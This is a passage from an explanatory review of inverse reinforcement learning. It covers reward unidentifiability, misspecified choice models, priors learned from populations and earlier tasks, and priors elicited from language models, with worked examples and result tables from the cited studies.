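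The kitchen table shows how a tiny change can have a large effect. If the table's potential is 1,000, a robot with the same reward function but a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9 earns 900 for arriving at the table and loses the equivalent of 890 for leaving, so it gains 10 by making a pointless detour. Raising the potential further can make this gain arbitrarily large. Small changes in the transition probabilities can have a similar effect. If a robot earns +100 when a coffee machine works and −100 when it fails, each press of the button is worth zero on average when the machine works half the time, but 2 when it works 51% of the time.

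A prior can remove some of these cases. If the observer considers only rewards that depend on the state and the action, not on the outcome, the coffee machine problem cannot arise. Skalse and Abate note that assumptions about the true reward are not enough, because the observer must also exclude the misleading alternatives from its candidates.

Observing the agent in different circumstances also helps. Cao and colleagues proved that observing two agents with the same reward function but different discount factors or transition probabilities is usually enough to identify that function up to an added constant. Suppose a second guest has the same tastes as the first but a discount factor of 0.8. If both had the shaped reward with a potential of 10, the second guest would gain 9 by going to the table and lose only 8 by leaving. If the second guest shows no interest in the table, that is evidence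 against the shaped reward. The proof requires the observer to know how random the agents are, and the two situations must differ enough in their effects. If the situations are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) had already used varied environments for agents that act optimally. According to Cao and colleagues, this recovers rewards that depend only on the state, up to scale and an added constant. An observer may not need to identify the reward completely. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that sufficiently different environments can guarantee that a reward transfers even if the observer cannot fully identify it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows for a demonstrator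 who is slightly mistaken about the task and finds that the learned reward then transfers about as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour.

### An unknown reward and an unknown planner

These results all assume that the observer knows how the agent chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They also grant the observer perfect knowledge of the environment and of the agent's policy, so there is nothing left to learn by watching. Their argument runs as follows:

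1. Behaviour is the result of applying a planner to a reward function, or π = p(R). The planner p covers everything that turns what an agent wants into what it does, including its biases. The observer knows π and has to infer both p and R.
2. Every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner. For example, a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π is compatible with any R.
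3. Reversing both parts leaves the behaviour unchanged. A rational agent with reward R does the same things as an anti-rational agent, which always makes the worst choices, with reward −R.
4. A preference for simple explanations does not separate these two agents. A program that describes one needs only a couple of minus signs to describe the other.
5. Some empty explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. One is that the agent wants nothing and just follows π. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce π, and this one contains hardly anything else.
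6. A realistic account of a person is more complicated, because it has to specify the person's biases as well.

An observer who relies only on behaviour and a preference for simplicity will therefore favour an empty explanation over the realistic one, and cannot tell a person's reward function from its opposite. In practice, this could lead to large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that for any policy an assistant follows, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half as much value as the worst possible mistake would.

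Observing the agent in varied environments doesn't solve this problem. If someone moves the coffee jar, an anti-rational guest who hates coffee will follow it to its new place. Asking the guest doesn't help either, since an answer is another action, and this guest would claim to love coffee.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description. This length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the realistic account is a single character. They therefore assume a reasonable language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Under that assumption, they prove the claims about reversed and empty explanations, but they only conjecture the claim about realistic accounts. One of their arguments for the conjecture concerns anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits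 of a social security number, changes what people will pay. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of a person would have to say by how much. If the conjecture were false, the observer might be able to reject the empty explanations, but R and −R would still be tied.

The main reply comes from Armstrong and Mindermann themselves, who point out that people judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree. People must therefore share assumptions about rationality that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation alone. An observer can hold such assumptions as priors. If the observer starts with odds of a million to one against anti-rational guests, no observation will weaken those odds, because the two explanations always predict the same behaviour. Most researchers build in an assumption like this without mentioning it.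 For example, flipping the signs of both β and the reward leaves the softmax probabilities of a single choice unchanged, so requiring β to be positive excludes the anti-rational agent.

Such priors might also come from the theory that many biases are a sensible use of limited time and computation. Armstrong and Mindermann think this theory would be extremely difficult to apply in practice. They also object that it would wrongly treat human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

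### How wrong the choice rule can be

If observers have to assume something about how people plan, they need to know how accurate that assumption must be. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) addresses this question, and Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper answers it in detail for the most common choice rules.

They found that, with unlimited data, a wrong β in the softmax rule only rescales the inferred reward, so the ranking of policies stays correct. With little data, a wrong β can still mislead the observer, as in the tea and coffee example. Any other error in the rule can make the full ranking wrong. If the observer needs only the best policy, the softmax rule works for any agent that tries every action sometimes and its best action most often. If the observer instead assumes that the agent always acts optimally, any error in that assumption can make the inference wrong.

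Errors about the discount factor or the environment are much more dangerous. Even a tiny error can leave the inferred reward about half the maximum distance from the true reward, so the two are nearly unrelated. This is worrying because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) applies the same framework to agents that discount the future non-exponentially, as people seem to.

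These are worst-case results, so they do not measure how often such errors would happen. Many of the bad cases involve strange rewards, such as an enormous bonus for arriving at a table, which a sensible prior would make improbable. Skalse and Abate have only preliminary results on what happens when some rewards are more probable than others.

### When the prior is wrong

Further observation can correct for a wrong prior if the true goal is on the observer's list, the choice rule is right, and the agent keeps acting in ways that distinguish this goal from the others. The prior's influence then fades, because it contributes a fixed amount to the log odds while each action adds, on average, a positive amount in favour of the true goal.

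For a list of separate goals, this can happen quickly. At β = 1, each step toward the coffee jar adds 1 to the log odds of coffee over tea. An observer who starts by giving coffee a probability of one in a thousand will consider it more likely than tea after 7 steps, and an observer who starts at one in a million will do so after 14.

A narrow prior over a quantity can last much longer. Suppose an observer expects a guest to take one spoonful of sugar, when the guest prefers three and the amount varies from cup to cup with a standard deviation of 1. With a bell-shaped prior, the observer's average estimate depends on how wide that prior is:

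| Cups observed | Prior with standard deviation 1 | Prior with standard deviation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 2.82 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 2.98 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 2.82 |

The wide prior has as much weight as one cup, and the narrow prior has as much as a hundred. Halving a prior's width quadruples its weight. An observer who takes a prior from a language model runs the same risk if the model's range is too narrow.

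A goal missing from the observer's list, like the waiter's meringue, has a prior probability of zero, which no observation can raise. Suppose the guest wants biscuits, which are next to the coffee jar, and the observer considers only tea and coffee, with odds of 4 to 1 for tea. After five steps at β = 1, the observer will be 97% sure that the guest wants coffee. The evidence has rightly outweighed the initial odds for tea, but the observer still assumes that the guest wants one of the two drinks.

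### Noticing that no candidate fits

An observer can sometimes detect that a goal is missing from its list, because the agent's behaviour looks strange under every goal on the list. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that uses this clue by estimating β along with the person's goal. The method represents a goal as a set of weights on features, such as the distance between a cup and a laptop, and keeps the overall size of the weights fixed so that values of β are comparable across goals.

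The robot gives a probability to each combination of goal and β, and updates these with Bayes' rule. If one goal explains the behaviour well, the combination of that goal and a high β becomes more probable. If no goal does, low values of β become more probable, whatever the goal. At β = 0 every goal predicts the same random behaviour, so the posterior over goals equals the prior. The robot therefore learns little about the goal from behaviour that none of the goals it considers can explain.

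Bobu and colleagues first asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot considered nine values of β between 0.01 and 100, and 19 combinations of weights on three features: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When the participants tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right goal and a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which none of the features measured, the robot spread its belief almost evenly over all the goals, at the lowest values of β.

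The method can also miss the problem. From a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot explained them well with the wrong goal and gave that goal a high β.

A second version of the method learns from pushes while the robot is moving. To save time, it estimates β by comparing each push with the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features in the robot's model. Pushing straight down is an efficient way to lower a cup. A person who is trying to turn the cup upright may also lower it a little, but inefficiently, which suggests that they were not trying to change its height. The robot then makes a smaller update when the push is less likely to have concerned a feature in its model.

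Another 12 people tested this version by correcting the height or the angle of a cup. The robot's final path was closer to the desired one than with a fixed β when the relevant feature was missing from the robot's list (p = 0.001), but there was no detectable difference when the feature was on the list (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning, although they rated the two methods about the same on how well the robot completed the task and understood what they wanted. The tasks were simple and involved few features.

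A low β may mean that the list lacks the right goal, that the choice rule is wrong, or that the person is careless, but it does not show which. In one test, participants tried to keep the cup close to the table, a goal that was on the list. Most lowered it gradually, whereas the robot's formula favoured moving it down at once, so a single demonstration gave no clear answer, although all 12 together pointed to the right goal. Longer lists of goals create the opposite problem, because some wrong goal will probably fit any single demonstration. Bobu and colleagues expect that only many varied demonstrations can expose the mismatch.

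Learning less also means keeping the prior, which is good only if the prior was reasonable. A robot that starts with the wrong goal and ignores a push it cannot explain will keep pursuing that goal. For tasks that a person and a robot do together, Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot instead stop and ask for clarification when β is low for every goal.

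## Priors learned from other agents and earlier tasks

When behaviour gives little information about a goal, the observer's conclusion depends mostly on its prior. The simplest way to get one is to choose a standard distribution by hand. The four that Ramachandran and Amir considered all treat the rewards of different states as independent, but they make different assumptions about typical rewards:

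- A uniform prior makes every reward between −Rmax and Rmax equally probable. The limit is itself an assumption, because any larger reward has a probability of zero.
- Under a Gaussian prior centred on zero, log probability falls with the square of the reward. One reward of 2 therefore lowers it twice as much as two rewards of 1, so the prior favours value spread over several states.
- Under a Laplace prior, log probability falls in proportion to the size of the reward, so those two cases are equally probable. It therefore tolerates a few large rewards better than the Gaussian does.
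- The Beta prior covers rewards between zero and Rmax and has peaks at both ends. In Ramachandran and Amir's formula, a reward at 1% of the maximum has five times the density of one in the middle.

The Beta formula is symmetric, so it implies that half the states are worth more than half the maximum. An observer who expects only a few goals, as in the planning problems the formula was meant for, would need a version that favours low values.

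*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) used a Dirichlet prior, which divides a total reward of one among the states. This fixes the scale of the rewards, so the observer can estimate β separately.

Researchers often choose a prior for convenience. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Two-person Zero-sum Games* (2014) uses Gaussian priors partly because they keep the calculation manageable. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a uniform prior but notes that a different prior could include knowledge of the task or the demonstrator.

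Data from earlier agents can replace some of this guesswork. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), a robot makes recommendations to a person who has to weigh health against time. The researchers started with a uniform prior and ran Bayesian IRL on data they had already collected. In one experiment, they used the average result as the prior for new participants. In another, they used the uniform prior again to represent a robot without such data.

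### The population as a prior

In a hierarchical model, each agent's reward function is drawn from a population distribution, and the agent's actions depend on that reward function. The observer estimates the population distribution from earlier agents' actions and uses it as the prior for the next agent's reward function.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf distinguish two ways to learn a prior from earlier agents. Empirical Bayes picks the single population distribution that best fits those agents. Hierarchical Bayes, which they used, puts a prior on the population distribution and keeps a posterior over it. The difference matters most when there are few earlier agents, because a single best fit ignores uncertainty about the population.

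The calculation is simplest when everything is Gaussian. Suppose agents' preferences have mean μ and variance τ² across the population, and each observation of an agent equals its preference plus noise with variance σ². After n observations with average x̄, the best estimate of the agent's preference is:

estimate = w μ + (1 − w) x̄, where w = σ² / (σ² + nτ²)

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls each agent's own average toward the population mean. Suppose guests like their tea brewed for 5 minutes on average, with a population variance of 1. Any one brew varies around the guest's preference with a variance of 4, because people get distracted. If a new guest's brews average 8 minutes, the estimate changes as follows:

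| Brews observed | Weight on the population mean | Estimated preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5.0 minutes |
| 1 | 0.8 | 5.6 minutes |
| 4 | 0.5 | 6.5 minutes |
| 16 | 0.2 | 7.4 minutes |

These weights follow from how much guests differ from one another and how much each guest varies from brew to brew, and earlier guests provide evidence about both. If the observer has seen one brew from each of many guests, those brews have a variance of about 5. Subtracting the noise variance of 4 leaves a variance of about 1 between guests.

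Averaging the posteriors for earlier guests would not make this correction. With a flat prior and one brew per guest, each posterior has a variance of 4 and the posteriors' centres have a variance of 5, so their average has a variance of 9. An observer who used this average as a prior would give the population mean a weight of 0.31 after one brew, instead of the correct 0.8.

In IRL, the observer sees actions rather than direct measurements of preference, so this formula holds only approximately. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf sampled from the posterior instead. They simulated agents whose reward functions came from a common population and used one 50-step demonstration from each. Their hierarchical method lost less value than a model that assumed a single shared reward function, and its advantage grew with the number of tasks. The shared-reward model slowly got worse as they added tasks, because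 each new demonstration came from an agent with a different reward function.

### Populations made of distinct types

A bell-shaped prior fits poorly when a population consists of distinct types of agent. If half the guests like their tea brewed for 2 minutes and half for 8, an observer who expects 5 minutes will be wrong about everyone. A better prior lists the types and the share of agents in each. The observer then applies Bayes' rule to the types, using a new guest's first few brews mainly to infer which type the guest is.

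The observer may not know how many types there are. In 2012, Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, handled this with a Chinese restaurant process. The name comes from an image of customers who enter a restaurant one at a time and tend to choose the busier tables, but sometimes start a new one. After M agents, of whom nₖ belong to type k, the prior for the next agent is:

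P(type k) = nₖ / (α + M) and P(new type) = α / (α + M)

The concentration parameter α controls how strongly the observer expects new types. If α = 1 and seven of ten earlier guests wanted tea while three wanted coffee, the prior probabilities for the next guest are 64% for tea, 27% for coffee and 9% for something new. After a hundred guests, the probability of a new type is about 1%. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives the rule by starting with a fixed number of types and letting that number grow without limit.

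A goal missing from the observer's list, such as the guest's biscuits, now has a small positive prior instead of zero, so behaviour that fits the goal can raise its probability. But the new type still has to be a combination of the features in the observer's model.

Choi and Kim tested the method on a simulated highway with three types of driver. They measured how much value a policy would lose if it followed the reward inferred from a new drive. The loss was 0.30 or 0.32, depending on the prior for new types, compared with 0.41 when they ignored the earlier drives. An older clustering method, limited to the correct number of three types, found only 2.2 on average and had a loss of 4.14. Raising the limit to six reduced the loss to 0.82, which was still worse than ignoring the earlier drives. Using information from other agents can therefore make the inference worse if the observer groups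 those agents badly.

Types are also hard to separate when they behave alike. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* tests the approach on a grid of coloured objects. With two types of agent, the method grouped every path correctly. With three, the grouping scored only 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The grid contained no blue objects, so agents that liked blue and disliked red could only avoid red, and their paths overlapped with those of agents that liked black. On a second grid with all the relevant colours, the grouping scored 0.48 because the paths still overlapped.

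The same process can divide up one agent's behaviour. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) describes a method by Michini and How that splits a demonstration into parts, each with its own simple subgoal.

### A starting point for a few demonstrations

Most of these methods describe rewards with a small set of features chosen by hand. A neural network can compute rewards directly from images, but it has far too many weights to fit from a few demonstrations. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) addressed this with meta-learning, which uses many earlier tasks to make a new one quicker to learn.

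Their method, MandRIL, stores the prior as θ, the starting weights of the reward network. For each training task i, Xu and colleagues divided the demonstrations into two sets and solved the following problem, where η is the step size:

φᵢ = θ − η ∇Lᵢ,train(θ)

choose θ to minimise Σᵢ Lᵢ,test(φᵢ)

The loss L is the negative log probability of the demonstrations, under a model where a path's probability rises exponentially with its total reward. The first line adjusts the reward network to one set of demonstrations, and the second measures how well the adjusted network predicts the other set. Training therefore favours starting weights that predict well after a small adjustment, even if they predict poorly before it.

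One set of tests used a simulated world seen from above. Each task had one goal object and two obstacles, and the agent preferred some kinds of ground to others. The network learned from demonstrations in one layout and had to give useful rewards in another. MandRIL did better than the alternatives when there were few demonstrations, even with objects that were new to it. A network trained from scratch caught up at about 20 demonstrations.

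The other tests took place in simulated houses, with first-person images and 1,413 tasks. The agent had to go to an object or room, or pick up an object and take it somewhere else. These are the success rates on new tasks, with five demonstrations of each:

| Method | Fetching, familiar houses | Navigation, familiar houses | Fetching, new houses | Navigation, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MandRIL's starting weights alone | 6.0% | 35.3% | 4.3% | 34.6% |
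| Trained from scratch | 42.4% | 87.9% | 48.1% | 89.9% |
| Ordinary pre-training, then adjusted | 37.3% | 83.7% | 38.3% | 89.7% |
| MandRIL | 52.3% | 90.7% | 56.3% | 91.0% |

Ordinary pre-training, which fits one reward function to all the training tasks, did worse than starting from random weights, a result known as negative transfer. MandRIL used the same earlier tasks and did better than both, mostly on the harder fetching tasks. But its starting weights rarely succeeded before the network had seen any demonstrations, so they are of little use in a cold start.

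MandRIL has no explicit Bayes step, so the balance between prior and evidence depends on the size and number of gradient steps taken from the starting weights, θ. If each step closes 10% of the remaining gap to the weights that best fit the demonstrations, θ counts for 90% after one step, 48% after seven and 12% after twenty. Xu and colleagues cite a proof that, for a linear model, a few such steps give the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior centred on θ. For a deep network, they call this a coarse approximation.

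The number of steps does not adapt to the amount of evidence. Because the loss is an average over demonstrations, twenty identical demonstrations move the network no further than one does, whereas under the shrinkage formula they would count for much more than one. Xu and colleagues also found that taking more steps, up to 20, improved results on new tasks even when they had trained the network with only one, so the best balance between the prior and the demonstrations was not the one used in training.

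### Reading a new agent from a few episodes

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network called ToMnet to predict what agents will do. The first of its three parts turns each of an agent's past episodes into a list of numbers and adds the lists together to describe the agent's character. The second summarises what the agent has done so far in the current episode. The third uses both to predict the agent's next action, which object it will take, or where it will go.

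Rabinowitz and colleagues treat the network's weights, which are the same for every agent, as the prior, and the description of a particular agent as the posterior. In many of the experiments, the number of past episodes given to the network varied during training and was sometimes zero. To predict well on average, the network had to learn how much to rely on one episode or ten, and what to predict for an agent with no past episodes.

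The simplest test used agents that ignored their surroundings and chose among five actions with fixed probabilities. Each population, which Rabinowitz and colleagues call a species, had a parameter α for how evenly its members tended to spread their choices. If an agent has taken an action c times in n observations, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it takes that action next as:

(α + c) / (5α + n)

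In a species with α = 0.01, almost every agent repeats a single action, so seeing an agent take an action once raises the predicted probability of that action from 20% to 96%. With α = 3, each agent's actions are much more varied, and the same observation raises the probability only to 25%. Five identical observations raise it to 99% in the first species and 40% in the second. ToMnet came close to these values without being given the formula. When trained on a mixture of the two species, it learned to predict both kinds of agent.

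In a second test, agents moved through a grid containing four objects, and each agent had a favourite. Even without past episodes of an agent, ToMnet predicted sensible behaviour, such as moving out of corners. Rabinowitz and colleagues penalised some agents so heavily for each step that they usually took the nearest object. If an agent had once taken a long path to an object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek that object again. If it had taken the nearest one, ToMnet's prediction was less certain, because the agent might have preferred that object or just avoided a longer walk.

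ToMnet also worked on agents that were themselves neural networks, training on 120 of them and predicting the behaviour of 120 others. One species of agent could see but had no memory, and ToMnet separated its members into two groups that the researchers had not known about. One group explored by following walls on the left and the other by following walls on the right. Another species was blind, so its behaviour gave no evidence about which object it preferred. For these agents, a version of ToMnet that stored its description of each agent as a probability distribution left its estimate of the preference at the prior.

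ToMnet sums its descriptions of past episodes instead of averaging them, so ten episodes can count for more than one. But it learns how to weigh those episodes against its prior only for the kinds of agent in its training data. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends the design to teams, using one model to predict several types of teammate from the viewpoints of different observers.

### Learning which preferences go together

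An observer can also learn how preferences are related across a population. If people who dislike a chatty tone usually want formal definitions, a new user's answer about one of these preferences is also evidence about the other. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in CAPE, a method that helps a language model adapt its answers to a new user.

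CAPE first learns from the complete preference profiles of many earlier users. One version groups users into types, as in the mixtures above. The version in the main tests uses linear regression to predict each preference from the ones a user has already stated. CAPE then asks a new user a few questions and updates its predictions for every other preference after each answer. It chooses questions by how uncertain its prediction of the answer is, or by how much the answer should reveal about the user as a whole. A separate language model, GPT-4.1, writes the response from the predicted profile.

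The data covered medical questions, mathematics, common sense and social reasoning, with 100 problems in each area and 50 simulated users for each problem. CAPE considered 15 possible preferences per problem, of which a user typically cared about two to four. It could ask five questions, and Bose and colleagues tested it on problems outside its training data. They scored each response on a scale where 0% is a generic response and 100% is one based on the user's full profile:

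| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population average, no questions | 73.2% | 74.3% | 82.1% | 72.4% |
| Language model trained to ask questions by reinforcement learning | 71.4% | 76.2% | 71.3% | 55.2% |
| CAPE | 77.4% | 80.1% | 87.3% | 78.2% |

CAPE did best in every area with about 12,000 parameters, while the language model had 8 billion. However, most of CAPE's score came from the population prior. Assuming that every user was average gave scores between 72% and 82%, and five questions added only four to six points. The reinforcement learning method scored below this baseline in three of the four areas.

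The questions helped because of the links between preferences. When Bose and colleagues removed those links, scores stayed close to the population average however many questions the system asked. Choosing the questions well mattered less, since CAPE did about as well after five well-chosen questions as after six random ones.

### The cost for unusual individuals

An obvious objection to population priors is that they misread people who differ from the population. The shrinkage formula shows how large this cost can be. Suppose a guest really prefers tea brewed for 8 minutes, which is three standard deviations above the population mean. The table compares the average squared error of an observer who uses the population prior with that of one who relies only on the guest's own brews:

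| Brews observed | No prior, any guest | With prior, average over all guests | With prior, 8-minute guest | Share of guests for whom the prior does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 5.92 | 1% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 8% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 13% |

Compared with knowing nothing about other people, the prior reduces the observer's average error at every stage but raises the error for unusual guests. As the observer sees more brews, the prior harms a larger share of guests but harms each of them less. This harm may not show up at all in an average over users.

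Rabinowitz and colleagues measured something similar by testing ToMnet on species other than the one it had trained on. Its predictions were worse for unfamiliar species, and its errors closely matched those Bayes' rule would produce with the wrong prior. For example, after seeing a varied agent act once, an observer who expects agents to repeat themselves will be 96% sure that the agent will repeat that action, although such an agent does so 25% of the time on average.

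CAPE's main results do not measure this drawback, because they are averages over simulated users. Bose and colleagues also removed preferences that fewer than three users held, which excludes some of the most unusual people from the test. A direct question can correct a wrong guess, but after five questions CAPE still has to predict ten of the fifteen preferences from what other users wanted, so someone who dislikes both a chatty tone and formal definitions may get the definitions anyway. Bose and colleagues recommend that systems tell users when a response relies on inferred preferences and let users correct them.

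A different prior can also reduce the harm. In the Gaussian formula, the weight on the population mean is the same whether a guest's brews average 5 minutes or 50. A prior that allows for new types can give the population less weight when a guest's behaviour fits none of the known types. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe a reinforcement learning approach that tests the prior against the data to help decide between the Bayesian posterior and an estimate from the data alone. Work on this approach was still mostly theoretical in 2015.

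## Priors drawn from language models

A population prior requires data on earlier agents who faced the same choices. A railway planning a new kind of train has no such data, because nobody has ridden it yet. A language model can help because its training text describes how people choose in many settings, including what they pay to save time and what they look for in a car. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) turns this knowledge into a prior for a user whose choices the observer has not yet seen.

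### Prices instead of coefficients

Their observer uses the multinomial logit model, which is the softmax rule with each option's value given by a weighted sum of its attributes, such as cost and travel time. The observer tries to infer the weights, or coefficients.

Coefficients are hard to elicit directly from a language model because they have no natural unit. The coefficient for travel time depends on whether the observer counts minutes or hours. It also depends on how consistently people choose, because the coefficients absorb the rationality parameter β. A commuter could say roughly what they would pay to save an hour, even though they could not say whether their coefficient for time is −0.01 or −0.1. That price is the ratio of the time coefficient to the cost coefficient, so β cancels.

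Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024), in *AutoElicit*, asked a language model for coefficients directly, mostly to predict medical diagnoses. They gave it 100 versions of the task description, requested a mean and standard deviation for each coefficient, and mixed the 100 answers into one prior. In a study of people with dementia, a model for detecting urinary tract infections became accurate over six months earlier with this prior than with an uninformed one. All the inputs were on a standard scale, and knowing whether a symptom raises or lowers the risk probably helps a lot in such a task. In a choice between a cheap slow train and an expensive fast one, however, the signs of the coefficients for price and travel time are obvious, and the answer depends on their sizes.

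### From an hour saved to a prior

One dataset in *Agentic-Priors* comes from a Swiss survey about Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed underground train. The prompt describes a traveller, for example a woman aged 39 to 54 who commutes in second class. It then asks how many francs she would pay to save an hour, and how much extra she would pay to travel by ordinary train or car instead of Swissmetro if time and cost were equal.

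Suppose the language model answers 30 francs an hour, and −5 francs for the ordinary train because she slightly prefers Swissmetro. Suppose also that fares in the survey have a standard deviation of 50 francs and travel times one of 60 minutes. (All these numbers are invented.) The conversion then has four steps:

1. Set the cost coefficient to −1 per franc. The time coefficient is then −30/60, or −0.5 per minute.
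2. Express each attribute in standard deviations. The coefficients become −1 × 50 = −50 for cost and −0.5 × 60 = −30 for time.
3. Divide both by the standard deviation of fares, which gives −1 for cost and −0.6 for time.
4. Place a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 around each coefficient.

Suppose the train costs 50 francs and takes 150 minutes, while Swissmetro costs 70 francs and takes 80 minutes. At the centre of this prior, an hour of travel counts as 30 francs, and the train carries a 5-franc penalty for being less attractive. The totals are then 130 francs for the train and 110 for Swissmetro. The 20-franc difference is 0.4 standard deviations of fares, so the softmax rule gives a 60% probability of choosing Swissmetro.

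Step 3 fixes the cost coefficient at −1 for everyone, which amounts to choosing β without input from the language model. In one dataset, on credit cards, the published attribute levels are disguised and have no monetary value, so the language model rates each level from −100 to 100 instead.

The Gaussian in step 4 is very wide. With the cost coefficient at −1, a standard deviation of 1 in the time coefficient corresponds to 50 francs an hour, so the prior gives a 27% probability to travellers who prefer longer journeys. This width lets the observer learn fast. If this traveller takes the train in the example, and the other coefficients stay fixed, the estimated price of an hour falls from 30 francs to about 4.

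### Accuracy before any choices

Arcanjo and colleagues tested the method on seven published datasets. Six contain hypothetical choices from surveys, and one contains real trips in London. They drew 100 test users from each dataset, held out three of each user's choices, and revealed the rest one at a time. The language model was Qwen3-32B, an open model that needs little enough compute to run for every new user. They chose the width of the Gaussian using 100 other users from the Swissmetro dataset and kept that width for every dataset.

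The table shows how often each method predicted the held-out choices correctly at cold start. With in-context learning, the same language model predicts the choice directly, without a choice model. The last column shows results for a hierarchical model fitted to all the other users in the dataset. All methods except the uninformed prior and AutoElicit also had each user's personal details.

| Dataset | Uninformed prior | AutoElicit | In-context learning | Agentic-Priors | Hierarchical model |
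|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro | 25.8% | 69.3% | 56.7% | 62.5% | 70.3% |
| London trips | 21.6% | 22.9% | 44.1% | 61.9% | 78.3% |
| Cars, US | 33.6% | 48.9% | 47.6% | 52.3% | 64.1% |
| Cars, China | 36.3% | 46.0% | 41.6% | 43.6% | 50.1% |
| Electric cars | 48.5% | 41.1% | 49.4% | 53.5% | 66.0% |
| Beer | 35.1% | 27.3% | 48.3% | 48.2% | 54.0% |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 66.1% | 56.1% | 62.7% | 74.5% |

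Agentic-Priors beat the uninformed prior on every dataset, by 5 to 40 percentage points. The two largest gains, on Swissmetro and the London trips, are inflated because the uninformed prior did worse there than random guessing. It averages over coefficients centred on zero, which favours options with extreme attributes. Random guessing would score 35% on Swissmetro and 25% on the London trips, and the gains over it are about 28 and 37 points.

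The method was significantly more accurate than AutoElicit on three datasets (London trips, electric cars and beer) and less accurate on Swissmetro. AutoElicit's coefficients were also badly scaled, and it had a higher log-loss than the uninformed prior on six of the seven datasets. Log-loss is the average of −log of the probability given to the option the user chose, so confident mistakes raise it the most. On electric cars AutoElicit scored 1.28, whereas giving both options 50% would score 0.69. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AutoElicit, which was not designed for choice data. It leaves a user's basic preference for one option, such as driving over walking, at a neutral value, which may explain its poor result on the London trips.

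In-context learning was never significantly better than Agentic-Priors, and it was significantly worse on the London trips and credit cards.

Most of the prior's value came from knowledge of people in general rather than from personal details. When the prompt described only the task, accuracy fell on Swissmetro, the London trips and beer, rose from 62.7% to 65.9% on credit cards, and did not change significantly on the other three.

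The choice of language model mattered little for accuracy. Arcanjo and colleagues tried seven other open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, and most came within a few points of the first. The exception was an older model, Gemma-3-12B, which gave implausibly large amounts of money and had a worse log-loss than the uninformed prior on two of the three datasets used to test it. They did not test the largest models.

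The advantage over the uninformed prior shrank quickly as observed choices accumulated. On the London trips, electric cars and beer datasets, a single observed choice closed the gap in accuracy, but not in log-loss. On Chinese cars, it shrank to between 1 and 3 points. On the other three datasets, a lead of 2 to 4 points remained after 6 to 12 choices.

### What the prior is worth in survey data

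A company that lacks data on its users could also collect some. To compare this with using a language model's prior, Arcanjo and colleagues fitted hierarchical models to random surveys of 2 to 400 users, and found the survey size at which these models began to predict new users better than the prior did. They call this size the exchange rate.

| Dataset | Surveyed users, by log-loss | Surveyed users, by accuracy |
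|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro | 10 | 6 |
| London trips | 18 | fewer than 6 |
| Cars, US | 7 | fewer than 2 |
| Cars, China | 6 | 3 |
| Electric cars | 18 | fewer than 3 |
| Beer | 38 | 65 |
| Credit cards | 12 | 4 |

The figure of 65 for beer is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 19 to 432. The log-loss figures are mostly higher because a hierarchical model fitted to a handful of people can be badly overconfident, which worsens its log-loss but doesn't affect its accuracy. On Chinese cars, the language model's prior is worth about six users even though its log-loss was slightly worse than that of the uninformed prior (1.15 against 1.10), mostly because a survey of six people predicts so poorly.

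In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked language models for priors over 178 statistics that are unlikely to appear in any text, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. They also found the priors only modestly useful, equivalent to about five samples from the real data. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the centre of the prior was closer to the truth than an estimate from five samples in 74% of cases for health, 51% for company finance and 37% for salaries. It was closer than an estimate from 30 samples in 38%, 51% and 9% of cases respectively.

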